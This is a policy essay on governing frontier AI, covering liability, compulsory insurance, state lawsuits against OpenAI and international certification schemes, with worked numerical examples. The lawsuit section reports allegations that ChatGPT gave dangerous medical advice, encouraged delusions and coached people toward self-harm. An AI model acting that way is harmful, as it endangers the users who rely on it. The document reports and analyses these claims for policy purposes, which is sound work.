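An auditor usually doesn't pay for the damage when a model it approved causes an accident. Liability law can make the developer pay, which gives the developer a reason to prevent accidents that no inspector has thought of. If insurance were compulsory, an insurer would also lose money when an accident happened.

### How damages do a regulator's work

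Suppose a developer's models have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that costs other people $10 billion. If courts always make the developer pay in full, this risk costs it $100 million a year on average. A safety programme that costs $40 million a year would cut the chance to 0.4 per cent and the expected damages to $40 million. The developer saves $60 million in expected damages by spending $40 million, so it will run the programme even if no official knows the programme exists.

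Now suppose the developer has assets of only $5 billion. It can't lose more than it has, so its expected payments are $50 million a year without the programme and $20 million with it. The programme saves the developer only $30 million, so it isn't worth buying, although the accident would be just as bad. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof".

If q is the chance that victims sue and win, the developer will pay for a precaution when

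cost of precaution < fall in accident probability × q × the smaller of harm and assets

A developer with plenty of money but only a 50 per cent chance of losing in court would also drop the programme to save $30 million.

### When liability beats safety rules

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with safety regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability works better when companies understand their own risks better than officials do. It can also be cheaper to run, because courts act only after harm occurs, while regulators must also check companies that never cause any. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or are unlikely to be sued.

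A numerical example in Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows the trade-off between regulation and liability. Each company could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and only the company knows its own figure. Each extra dollar spent on care cuts the chance of an accident by about a tenth. The regulator knows only that the average harm is $55,000, so it makes every company spend $86.12 on care. That is too much for companies that could cause less harm than average and too little for those that could cause more. Liability lets each company choose how much to spend, but companies spend too little if they might escape paying for the harm they cause.

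| Company's assets and chance of being sued | Better tool on its own | Best standard if liability also applies |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90 per cent | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 and 65 per cent | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 and 50 per cent | Safety rule | $86.12 |

In the first two cases, using regulation and liability together is better than using either alone. The regulator can set a lower standard because the threat of damages makes the more dangerous companies go beyond it. In the third case, liability is too weak to add anything.

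Frontier developers know far more about their models than most ministries do, which favours liability. But the largest possible losses exceed any company's assets, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used. Governments may also know more than developers about some dangers, such as biological weapons. Shavell finds that when a regulator knows a risk is worse than companies believe, a safety standard can correct the companies' mistake. Liability therefore suits faulty medical advice or biased hiring software better than it suits catastrophes.

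Safety rules can also make it easier to sue. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a company's breach of safety duties in the AI Act can lead a court to presume that its product was defective, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*. A country with few inspectors could copy that presumption so victims would not always have to explain what went wrong inside a model.

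Contracts can take away much of this protection. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what a customer can recover to the fees it paid over the previous 12 months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. A hospital that paid $50,000 for a year's service could recover no more than that, even if the model's errors cost it millions. A legislature could refuse to recognize such limits for some kinds of harm, though a developer might then charge more or leave a small market.

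### Putting an insurer in the auditor's place

Insurance can restore a judgment-proof developer's incentive to invest in safety. Suppose the law requires the developer with $5 billion in assets to buy $10 billion of cover. Its insurer expects to pay out $100 million a year without the safety programme and $40 million with it. If the insurer passes on the saving, the programme cuts the premium by $60 million and is again worth its $40 million cost.

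Insurance rewards a developer for running a safety programme only if the insurer can tell whether the programme exists. If the insurer charges every developer $100 million regardless, the programme doesn't lower the developer's premium, and the developer has less reason to be careful than it did without insurance. Insurers therefore inspect their clients, attach conditions to policies and usually leave the client to pay part of any loss.

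In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes requiring frontier developers to buy liability insurance. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, published it on 29 July, days after the House bill to license independent verification organizations (IVOs) appeared. He objects, as others have, that developers would choose and pay the IVOs and that a weak government would struggle to police them.

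An insurer has a financial reason to assess a developer's risk accurately, since it has to pay the claims if its estimate is too low and loses the client if it is too high. To make the assessment, the insurer could hire the same specialists as an IVO, or the IVO itself. The dishonest auditor described in the previous section loses money only if someone exposes its report, whereas an insurer pays when the accident happens, whether or not anyone can show that its assessment was careless.

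Weil's precedents include Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and the crash-prevention ratings that American car insurers fund. An advocate chose these examples, and they don't show how much the insurers improved safety. Shipping shows more directly how insurance can control access to a market. Nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers without liability cover. When the United States and its European allies cut off that cover for ships carrying Iranian crude in 2012, Iran's exports fell sharply, according to CSIS. A port official only has to ask for an insurance certificate, and a health ministry could ask for one when buying an AI system.

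A certificate of insurance is worth little if courts can't hold developers liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on the state's plans for frontier AI, that insurance probably won't work without liability. If nobody can successfully sue a developer, its liability insurer has no claims to pay and no reason to inspect the developer.

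#### Pricing without a loss history

Insurers normally set premiums from records of past claims, and there are few for frontier AI. Losses so far range from C$812 for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before they had a history of losses. They can charge more when evidence is limited, which gives developers a reason to give evaluators more access. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company, and a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights would trigger a new assessment.

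The nuclear example is less encouraging than it sounds because, as CSIS points out, the American government had to back reactor insurance in 1957 when private insurers would not offer it at a price the utilities could pay. Weil argues that a developer that can't afford its premium should slow down or change course. That is right if the premium reflects how dangerous the developer's work is, but an insurer that can't tell safe developers from dangerous ones may overcharge both.

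#### Losses no insurer could pay

An insurer can also be judgment-proof. Weil cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and accepts that no private insurer could cover an AI catastrophe on that scale. The premium reflects only what the insurer could pay, so for the worst accidents an insurer's incentives are hardly better than an auditor's.

Shared models create the same problem at a smaller scale. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 million to an AI error in a given year. If the errors are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, and the chance of paying more than $200 million is below 0.2 per cent. If all the hospitals use one model and any fault would affect them all, the expected cost is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1 per cent chance of owing $10 billion. Few insurers would hold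 that much capital to earn premiums on an expected loss of $100 million.

As remedies, Weil proposes that insurers disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and that public officials oversee the risks that premiums don't reflect. Weil also suggests that all frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any of them, as American nuclear operators do. If six developers were worth $500 billion each, $3 trillion would be available to pay a judgment instead of $500 billion, still less than a fifth of the estimated cost of Covid-19. The catastrophe might also wipe out much of the developers' value.

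He also wants courts to award punitive damages for near misses. If an incident had a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the developer would owe $10 billion, which a large company could pay. But a jury would have to estimate that probability, which would be difficult.

#### Competition among insurers

Insurers compete for clients too, and they can attract them with cheap policies that impose few conditions. Like a lax verifier, an insurer that undercharges for a rare catastrophe may face no consequences for many years, and by then its managers may have collected their bonuses and left. Weil's argument is much stronger for frequent losses.

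Compulsory insurance would reduce the number of technical judgments the government had to make. Weil says the government would need no expertise in AI, because it would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. That seems too optimistic, because an official can't tell whether an insurer has enough capital without some idea of how likely accidents are and how many clients one fault could affect. A small country could leave more of these judgments to others by accepting policies only from insurers that a stronger financial regulator supervised.

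### What insurers were offering in 2025 and 2026

Most of the large insurers were moving away from covering AI. More than 60 American insurers filed in 2026 for permission to exclude AI from future policies, and state insurance commissioners had approved over 80 per cent of such requests by April, according to CSIS. A standard exclusion for generative AI, which any insurer can add to a general liability policy, took effect on 1 January 2026. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely alleged that it had used AI.

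A filing lets an insurer exclude AI but doesn't show that it has done so. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. Many existing policies don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this omission could lead to disputes over claims. In October the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

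Some insurers offer cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. Beazley asks clients how they govern their AI before it will insure them, which is the kind of private inspection Weil has in mind. But specialist policies pay at most about $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover by October 2025, when it already faced claims worth billions.

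According to CSIS, insurers are retreating mainly because they often don't know which models a client uses, what the client uses them for or whether its safeguards exist. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, a government backstop for the largest losses and licensed IVOs to check clients' claims. Insurers may therefore need the verifiers that Weil wants them to replace, although they could hire the verifiers themselves.

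CSIS also argues that uninsured activities are effectively prohibited for many businesses. That may be true of a hospital whose lenders require insurance, but frontier developers have kept releasing models with far less insurance than they might need. If insurers withdraw, the companies that stop using AI may be the cautious ones with assets to lose.

### Suing OpenAI without an AI regulator

American states have been using general law against OpenAI. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own state's courts. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, with investigators, lawyers and the power to demand documents. The suits rely mainly on laws against unfair and deceptive business practices.

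The states suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and coached people to harm themselves or others, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also say OpenAI misled the public about how well it tested the product. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. Some or all of the alleged harms may predate the version for teenagers that it introduced in August.

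The complaints go well beyond harm to children. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, Arizona also accuses OpenAI of failing to secure its test environments and hiding the resulting hacks from consumers. California's frontier AI law did not cover the hack at Hugging Face, so a general law against deception may cover an incident that a specialized law missed.

The states want civil penalties, the deletion of data and court orders that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts specific safeguards. Florida sued in June, and *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September it asked a court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. A judge who granted that request would have to do a regulator's job, deciding which guardrails were good enough, without a regulator's technical staff.

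Public lawsuits address one of the weaknesses Shavell identified. A person who received bad advice from a chatbot may have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer, but a state can sue over thousands of such cases at once. OpenAI has money, American offices and customers in every state, so it can't ignore a judgment the way Clearview AI has ignored European fines.

The earlier litigation against Meta shows that lawsuits can lead to large settlements and safety changes, but slowly. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued the company over harm to young users, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and to stronger protections for children. A settlement of that size would be 60 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. But three years is a long time in AI, and the safety measures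 bound only Meta. The suits against OpenAI show that states can bring such cases without an AI regulator, but they are only weeks old, so it is not yet clear whether the states can win.

Deception law punishes a company for saying that its product is safe when it isn't, so a developer could reduce its liability by promising less. The claims that ChatGPT is unfair or defective by design don't depend on OpenAI's promises, but they may be harder to prove.

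### Courts, regulators or nothing

The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on whether courts can resist a rich defendant. An American state can rely on its courts to do so, but in some places companies can bribe, intimidate or outlast judges. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2003) compares private lawsuits, safety rules, a combination of the two, and doing nothing.

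In the working-paper version of the model, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) assume that a company can pay a certain sum to defeat enforcement, and will do so if the penalty is higher than that sum. A penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter violations without exceeding what the company would pay to defeat enforcement.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 million. If an inspector has a 50 per cent chance of noticing that it is missing, the fine must be at least $2 million to deter a company from skipping it. The precaution cuts the chance of an accident from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. A court that penalizes only companies that skipped the precaution must charge at least $10 million per accident ($1 million / 0.10). A court that makes companies pay for every accident must charge at least $20 million, because the precaution lowers the chance of paying by only 5 percentage points.

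| Cost of defeating enforcement | What can still deter the company |
|---|---|
| Below $2 million | Nothing |
| $2 million to $10 million | Safety rules |
| $10 million to $20 million | Safety rules, or liability for careless companies |
| Above $20 million | Any of these, including liability for every accident |

Courts are the better choice when they can resist pressure, because safety rules also force precautions on companies that don't need them. Suppose a $1 million precaution cuts the chance of an accident by 5 percentage points, but only at half of all companies. Requiring it of every company is worthwhile only when an accident would cost more than $40 million, the point at which the expected saving per company (0.5 × 0.05 × $40 million) equals the $1 million cost.

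The model shows that relying on the deterrence condition from the first section can backfire. When the chance of being penalized is low, the condition requires an enormous fine, which gives the company more reason to bribe officials or drag out the case. Large companies are the hardest to deter because the damages they owe grow with their size, while the cost of bribing a judge may not.

If the company can defeat enforcement for less than $2 million, the best policy is to do nothing. A rule that companies can cheaply defeat prevents no accidents, and the corruption harms the country. Glaeser and Shleifer cite the anti-monopoly commission that Russia created in 1992 under pressure from Western donors. The commission could not stand up to large enterprises, so it drew up lists of small firms such as bakeries, which often paid bribes to be removed.

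Poland and the Czech Republic offer an example of regulation working where courts did not. In the 1990s Poland set up an independent securities commission with strict rules, while the Czech Republic left investors to the courts. The Polish market grew quickly, and fraud ruined the Czech one. Two countries are too few to show that regulators are better in general, and critics dispute that they are. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* argues that companies can subvert both courts and regulators, so neither is better in every case.

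The case for doing nothing also rests on the assumption that enforcement will stay as easy to defeat as it is now. Glaeser and Shleifer acknowledge that laws can make it harder to defeat by building up the state's ability to enforce them. A government that starts with a few simple rules might be able to enforce more difficult ones later, which it could not do by waiting.

The model covers only one country, and the result changes when harm crosses borders. Suppose an accident would cost $60 million, only $20 million of it in the developer's home country. Safety rules would work there, and they would be worthwhile for the world because $60 million is above the $40 million threshold. But a government that counts only its own citizens' losses would count $20 million and do nothing, leaving foreigners to bear most of the cost.

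If a developer can easily defeat any rule its government passes, it is pointless for that government to pass one alone, however large the damage abroad. But other countries have a reason to act. They could pay for better inspectors in the developer's country, or penalize the developer wherever it has assets and the courts are harder to corrupt.

A weak state that suffers the harm can also use stronger courts. Governments outside the United States are already bringing cases, as the Canadian province of British Columbia did when it sued OpenAI in September 2026. A poorer country could require foreign developers that sell to its hospitals to carry insurance that lets its citizens claim in, say, a London court. Its own judges would not have to stand up to the developer, but its officials would still have to turn away sellers without insurance.

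## International bodies

A weak state can use another country's courts or share a regulator with its neighbours. Governments have considered sharing regulators for electricity and telephones for years, because power lines and cables cross borders. *Supranational Infrastructure Regulation* (Estache and Wren-Lewis, 2012) describes arrangements ranging from a regional agency that trains officials and compares countries' results, but has no power over policy, to one whose decisions bind the member governments. In between, an agency might set policy and leave each country to carry it out, or handle only cross-border matters.

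### What a shared regulator can add

In *Can supranational infrastructure regulation compensate for national institutional weaknesses?*, Auriol, Estache and Wren-Lewis (2017) use Laffont's model of a regulator and a monopoly to work out what changes when several countries share the regulator. They examine whether sharing helps with each of the four institutional limits from the first section.

The simplest gain from an international body is pooled expertise, which African medicines agencies already get from their joint reviews. Auriol and colleagues doubt that governments would hand over all regulation, so they suggest giving the shared body only the most technical tasks. For AI, that would probably mean testing frontier models.

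A shared regulator may also be harder to lobby. In the model, each country has one firm, which can spend money on lobbying or bribes to make the regulator favour the industry. Let G(b) be the extra profit a firm gets from its own country's regulator by spending b. The firm keeps spending until another dollar brings back only a dollar. If N countries share a regulator that sets one policy for all of them, the N firms share whatever favour one of them buys, so a dollar of lobbying brings the firm that spent it only one Nth as much. It stops where

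G′(b) = N

Here G′(b) is the extra profit that one more dollar of lobbying would bring under a national regulator, where N is 1. Suppose G(b) is 20 times the square root of b, both in millions of dollars. A firm will then spend $100 million lobbying a national regulator but only $1 million lobbying one that ten countries share. Each firm would like the others to pay for the lobbying.

Auriol and colleagues point out that this works only if the firms can't agree to lobby together. The assumption that each country has its own firm matters even more for AI, because the same few developers sell almost everywhere. A developer now has to win over ten governments to benefit in ten markets. If those governments shared a regulator, it would have to persuade only that one, so sharing might increase lobbying.

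The argument about bribery is stronger. If a shared regulator and a national one both collect information about a company, the company has little reason to pay one official to hide a finding that another may report.

A shared regulator can also make rules last longer, because one government can't reverse them alone. Suppose each of three governments has a 30 per cent chance of wanting to scrap a safety rule after its next election. A national rule then has a 30 per cent chance of being scrapped. If all three governments must agree to scrap a shared rule, the chance is 2.7 per cent (0.3^3), provided their politics are independent. A developer would have more reason to spend money on complying with the shared rule.

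But the same veto also makes outdated rules harder to change. If each of ten members has an independent 80 per cent chance of supporting a new definition of a frontier model, the chance that all ten will agree is only about 11 per cent. This is a serious drawback when a computing threshold can become obsolete in a year or two.

### How it can make things worse

Auriol and colleagues conclude that policymakers are too optimistic about supranational regulation. Governments rarely shrink their own agencies when they join a regional one, so the new body competes with them for the few experts in the region. National officials may also put less effort into collecting information when they no longer make the decisions.

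A government may even help its own company deceive the shared regulator. Suppose two countries share a regulator, and a company earns excess profits because the regulator doesn't know its true costs. The two countries' taxpayers each cover half of that excess. Raising a dollar in tax costs the economy more than a dollar, because taxes discourage work and investment, so call the cost 1 + λ. If one country receives a share α of the company's profits, its government gains from hiding the evidence when

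α > (1 + λ) / 2

When λ is 0.3, a country that receives more than 65 per cent of the profits is better off if the regulator never finds out. An international AI regulator that relied on developers' home governments for information would have the same problem, because those governments would often gain the most from withholding it.

Responsibility also becomes less clear. When something goes wrong, a minister can blame the regional body, which citizens can't vote out. Few regions have a parliament or court strong enough to hold the body to account, so one or two large members may control it. Regional bodies also tend to promote the same kind of institution everywhere, such as an independent agency, which works less well in a country whose civil servants have never had much independence.

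These are mostly predictions from theory. Auriol and colleagues give examples, such as European governments that limited market integration by protecting their national electricity companies, but they do not estimate how often a shared regulator does more harm than good.

### Who enforces the rules in nuclear power, aviation and finance

International bodies already check governments' conduct in several dangerous or sensitive industries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) compares some of these bodies as models for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits governments' oversight of airlines and airports, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reviews governments' measures against money laundering and terrorist financing.

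| | IAEA | ICAO | FATF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a government has to do | Declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check it | Oversee aviation to a common minimum standard | Pass laws against illicit finance and apply them |
| Who checks | The agency's own inspectors, at the facilities | ICAO's auditors, who examine the national regulator | Experts from other governments |
| What follows a bad result | The agency can refer the case to the UN Security Council | ICAO publishes the result, and other countries can restrict the airlines | FATF puts the country on a public "grey" or "black" list |
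| Who can impose a cost | The Security Council, where five countries have a veto | Countries with large aviation markets | Banks and governments in the main financial centres |

#### Nuclear inspections

The IAEA's record shows how much depends on the Security Council. In 1992 its inspectors found evidence that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and the agency referred the case to the Council the following year. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In Iraq, the agency inspected declared sites for years without finding a secret weapons programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity. These are its best-known failures, and they are weak evidence of how many countries never started a weapons programme because they expected inspectors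 to find it.

An AI inspection system modelled on the IAEA's would be weakest against the United States and China, the countries that matter most for AI. The leading developers are based there, and both countries have a veto in the Security Council. Inspectors could also take secrets back to their own countries. According to Trager and colleagues, some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology, and a rival's engineers would learn a great deal from a visit to a frontier developer.

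#### Aviation audits

ICAO can't ground a plane, but its audits matter because governments with valuable markets act on its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses other countries' oversight and puts those that meet the ICAO minimum in Category 1 and those that don't in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can't start or expand services to the United States. The European Union has a related policy, and China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet ICAO standards.

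The FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021. Mexican airlines kept their existing American routes but couldn't add new ones. The FAA also helped the Mexican aviation agency fix the faults, and restored Category 1 in September 2023 once Mexico met the standard again. One country's recovery can't show how much the sanction contributed or whether flying became safer. Trager and colleagues credit most of the safety gains in aviation to the combined work of national regulators, regional bodies and the industry, and relatively little of the direct effect to ICAO.

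The United States lost very little by refusing Mexican airlines new flights, because passengers could take an American airline instead. That makes the threat of refusal believable. A country would lose much more by refusing the best AI models.

#### Financial lists

In a FATF review, experts from other countries check whether a government has the required laws and use 11 outcomes to judge whether those laws work. FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on the grey list and the most dangerous on the black list. Banks then treat dealings with a listed country as riskier, which can make payments slower and more expensive. FATF put Pakistan on the grey list in June 2018 and took it off in October 2022, after the government completed 34 required actions.

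Pakistan's case suggests that a public list can make a government act, at least formally, but it doesn't show that less money reached terrorists. FATF's reviews of results are meant to catch governments that pass the right laws and then ignore them. This makes the reviews more useful than the AI indices that give full marks for any law in force.

Trager and colleagues cite a study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely than others to have their intended effects. This fits the aviation and financial cases, where the penalty for a bad result is reduced access to a market. But governments may add trade terms mainly to treaties they already intend to enforce, so the trade terms may explain only part of the difference. The WHO's benchmarking of medicines agencies also grades regulators, but a low grade carries no comparable penalty.

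### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries' oversight of AI, much as ICAO audits their oversight of aviation. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, whose products the scheme would cover. It would work in five steps:

- Member countries agree on minimum standards for civilian AI.
- Each country writes the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the job of applying them.
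- The organization checks the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it, then certifies the country or refuses to.
- Certified countries ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones.
- They can also stop exporting advanced chips and models to uncertified countries.

The standards might require licences for training any model with more than 10^24 operations, for companies that train large models, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a data centre with 1,000 chips would take about a month to reach the threshold for models. Trager and colleagues expected that threshold to need regular adjustment.

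Companies would deal mainly with their own country's regulator, so they would not have to open their laboratories to foreign inspectors. A government without the staff to monitor companies could ask the organization to do it. This is the part of the plan most useful to a weak state, which would get experienced inspectors without recruiting or training them. But the home state would still have to decide cases and collect fines. If it didn't, it could lose its certificate and its access to other members' markets.

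In a stricter version, a country has to put the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement normally takes political effort, so each government waits for the others to do it. Here the restrictions apply automatically, and a government that didn't want to impose them would have to persuade the other members or risk losing its own certification.

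The stricter version is also more fragile. Suppose five countries with 40, 20, 15, 15 and 10 per cent of world AI sales are members, and each stays only while the other members together account for at least 45 per cent. If the smallest leaves, the others stay. But if the largest leaves, the remaining partners of the country with 20 per cent account for only 40 per cent, so it leaves too, and the other three follow. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could cause such a cascade, though the standards might survive in the weaker version.

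### If the leading AI states stay out

The plan assumes that countries with advanced AI industries have begun to regulate them and want other countries to do the same. Trager and colleagues recognize that the permanent members of the Security Council have less in common on AI than on nuclear weapons or aviation, and suggest that a smaller group could start without them. It is unclear how much that group could achieve if neither the United States nor China joined.

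The organization would certify countries, so an American developer could not earn a certificate by meeting the standards itself. OpenAI could accept every standard and still lose access to the members' markets if the US government refused to take part. OpenAI might lobby the government to join, but a competitor could lobby it to stay out.

The import ban would also hurt the members. Suppose their businesses pay $10 billion a year for American AI services that are worth $40 billion to them. A ban would take $10 billion in sales from the American developers and $30 billion in net benefit from the members. If a developer in a certified country offered a substitute worth $35 billion for the same price, the ban would cost the members only $5 billion. But the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese, so the members would have to ban it too.

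Even a determined group would struggle to enforce the ban. Trager and colleagues note that software is harder to control than physical goods. A customs officer can turn away a shipment from an uncertified factory, but engineers can use an American model to design a car without leaving any trace of it in the car, and a company can download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers.

The members might have more influence through exports. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply other equipment and materials. The Netherlands and Japan have both shown interest in AI safety agreements. But ASML's machines depend on American components, and the United States could retaliate in many other ways, so the Netherlands would take a considerable risk.

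Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, makes a broader criticism of plans for global AI governance, which is that the need for an institution is much easier to explain than why those with power would build it. Governments control markets and supplies, while a few companies decide what to build and when to release it, and both may be unwilling to use their power for a common purpose. Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions usually follow a crisis, as the United Nations followed the Second World War. Governments sometimes act faster, as they did with the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

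A group without the United States or China would do better to certify companies rather than jurisdictions. A developer could then get access to the group's markets even if its government did not join, and members could keep using its models as long as it met their standards. But foreign inspectors would need to see some of the secrets that jurisdictional certification was meant to keep within the developer's country. The group would also need a large market, because a developer can abandon a small one.

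### Countries that can't pass the audit

A scheme that penalizes countries for poor oversight will affect some that refuse to regulate and others that can't. Suppose a poor country's companies export $500 million a year in services that use AI, and losing the scheme's certificate cuts those exports by 20 per cent. If the government collects 15 per cent of the lost sales in tax, it loses $15 million a year. A small AI regulator might cost $5 million a year, so the government has a good financial reason to create one. But if the country has no engineers to staff it, the government loses the revenue and still can't regulate.

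The penalty also falls largely on people who had no part in the failure. A call centre in Dhaka that used AI responsibly could still lose foreign customers because the Bangladeshi government had not set up a regulator. Rich countries would have written most of the standards, and their regulators would find them easiest to meet.

Defenders of certification can reply that the organization should help governments as well as grade them. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, it could lend a government experts, help build a regulator, or monitor companies at the government's request. ICAO and the International Maritime Organization, which audits governments' oversight of shipping, both give their members substantial help. The FAA's work with Mexico shows that a country imposing a penalty can also help the penalized country get it lifted.

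This is a good reply if the organization helps a country before penalizing it. It could give the country a provisional certificate while it accepted assistance, and withdraw market access only if it refused help or made no progress for several years. A poor country with no large data centres would have little to oversee, so monitoring it should be cheap. Without some penalty, though, a developer could move to whichever country regulated least.

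Foreign experts can help by testing a model, but they can't stop a president from protecting a favoured investor. Someone also has to pay them. Chesterman writes that when governments discussed AI at the United Nations' Summit of the Future in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious institution.

### Paris, Bridgetown and the position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no international body could certify a country's oversight of frontier AI or penalize a developer. Governments had agreed on some principles for cooperation.

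President Macron hosted a meeting in Paris on 9 November that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the call's first signers as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The list was open to additions. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but not Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list.

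*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the declaration, although the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Two of the leading American developers signed it even though their government had not. That makes certifying companies look more realistic than certifying countries, at least for now.

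The developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to have a way to shut down any model under their control, including during training and internal use. This would cover accidents during testing, like the ones in the summer of 2026. Their promise on outside testing is weaker, because they will support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth. There are no common limits on how much risk a developer may take.

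The signers also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognize. That promise could eventually mean a good deal in Europe, but in a country with no such authority there are no standards for it to cover.

Weak states may benefit more from the plan to publish evaluation results. The signers agreed to release non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test methods as well as results. An official in Freetown could then compare models without running the tests. But the companies will probably consider many of the most important findings sensitive, and the declaration sets no date for the repository.

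The United Nations has a wider membership but less agreement on what to do. A UN advisory body counted seven major international AI initiatives in 2024, according to Chesterman, who worked on its report. Only the G7 members had joined all of them, and about 100 countries had joined none.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He spoke at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) says countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that common methods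 for verifying risks were also needed, and that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned trust because governments held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Guterres has proposed standards and oversight, but unlike in those industries, nobody has agreed to close a market to countries or companies that ignore them.

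The Bridgetown summit also called on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants suggested regional pools of chips, shared by several countries, so that researchers in small countries could run tests they could not otherwise afford. Sharing chips is more modest than sharing a regulator and should be easier to agree on. The countries would still need researchers and access to the models they wanted to test.

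The one-year deadline gives governments until November 2027. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so the next Secretary-General will have to persuade them to meet it.

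## Several overlapping authorities: polycentric governance

While governments discuss an international body, AI companies already answer to several authorities at once. In 2026 OpenAI faced questions from European officials and lawsuits from nine American states and a Canadian province. What critics call a patchwork, supporters call polycentric governance, in which several decision centres are formally independent but take account of one another.

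Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren made the case for polycentric governance in 1961, when reformers wanted to merge the many municipalities, school districts and water boards around big American cities. They argued that these separate bodies could work as a system if they made contracts with one another and had somewhere to take their disputes. Elinor Ostrom later found that small police forces patrolled their neighbourhoods at least as well as large forces patrolled similar areas, but that larger units were better at specialized work such as running crime laboratories. By analogy, larger bodies may be better at testing frontier models, while small local ones may do at least as well at noticing when a hospital misuses an AI tool.

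Several authorities form a system only if each can act, each can see what the others are doing, and they have a way to settle conflicts. European privacy regulators could read one another's rulings on Clearview AI, but none could collect its fine, so one more ruling added little. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026), which simulates AI agents that set up and leave governing bodies, uses a similar test. It counts a period as polycentric only if at least two bodies have a workable number of members.

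### What a second watcher adds

Suppose two authorities look for the same breach independently, with chances a and b of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If two authorities each have an independent 30 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51 per cent. With ten, it is 97 per cent. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that this kind of redundancy makes a polycentric system resilient.

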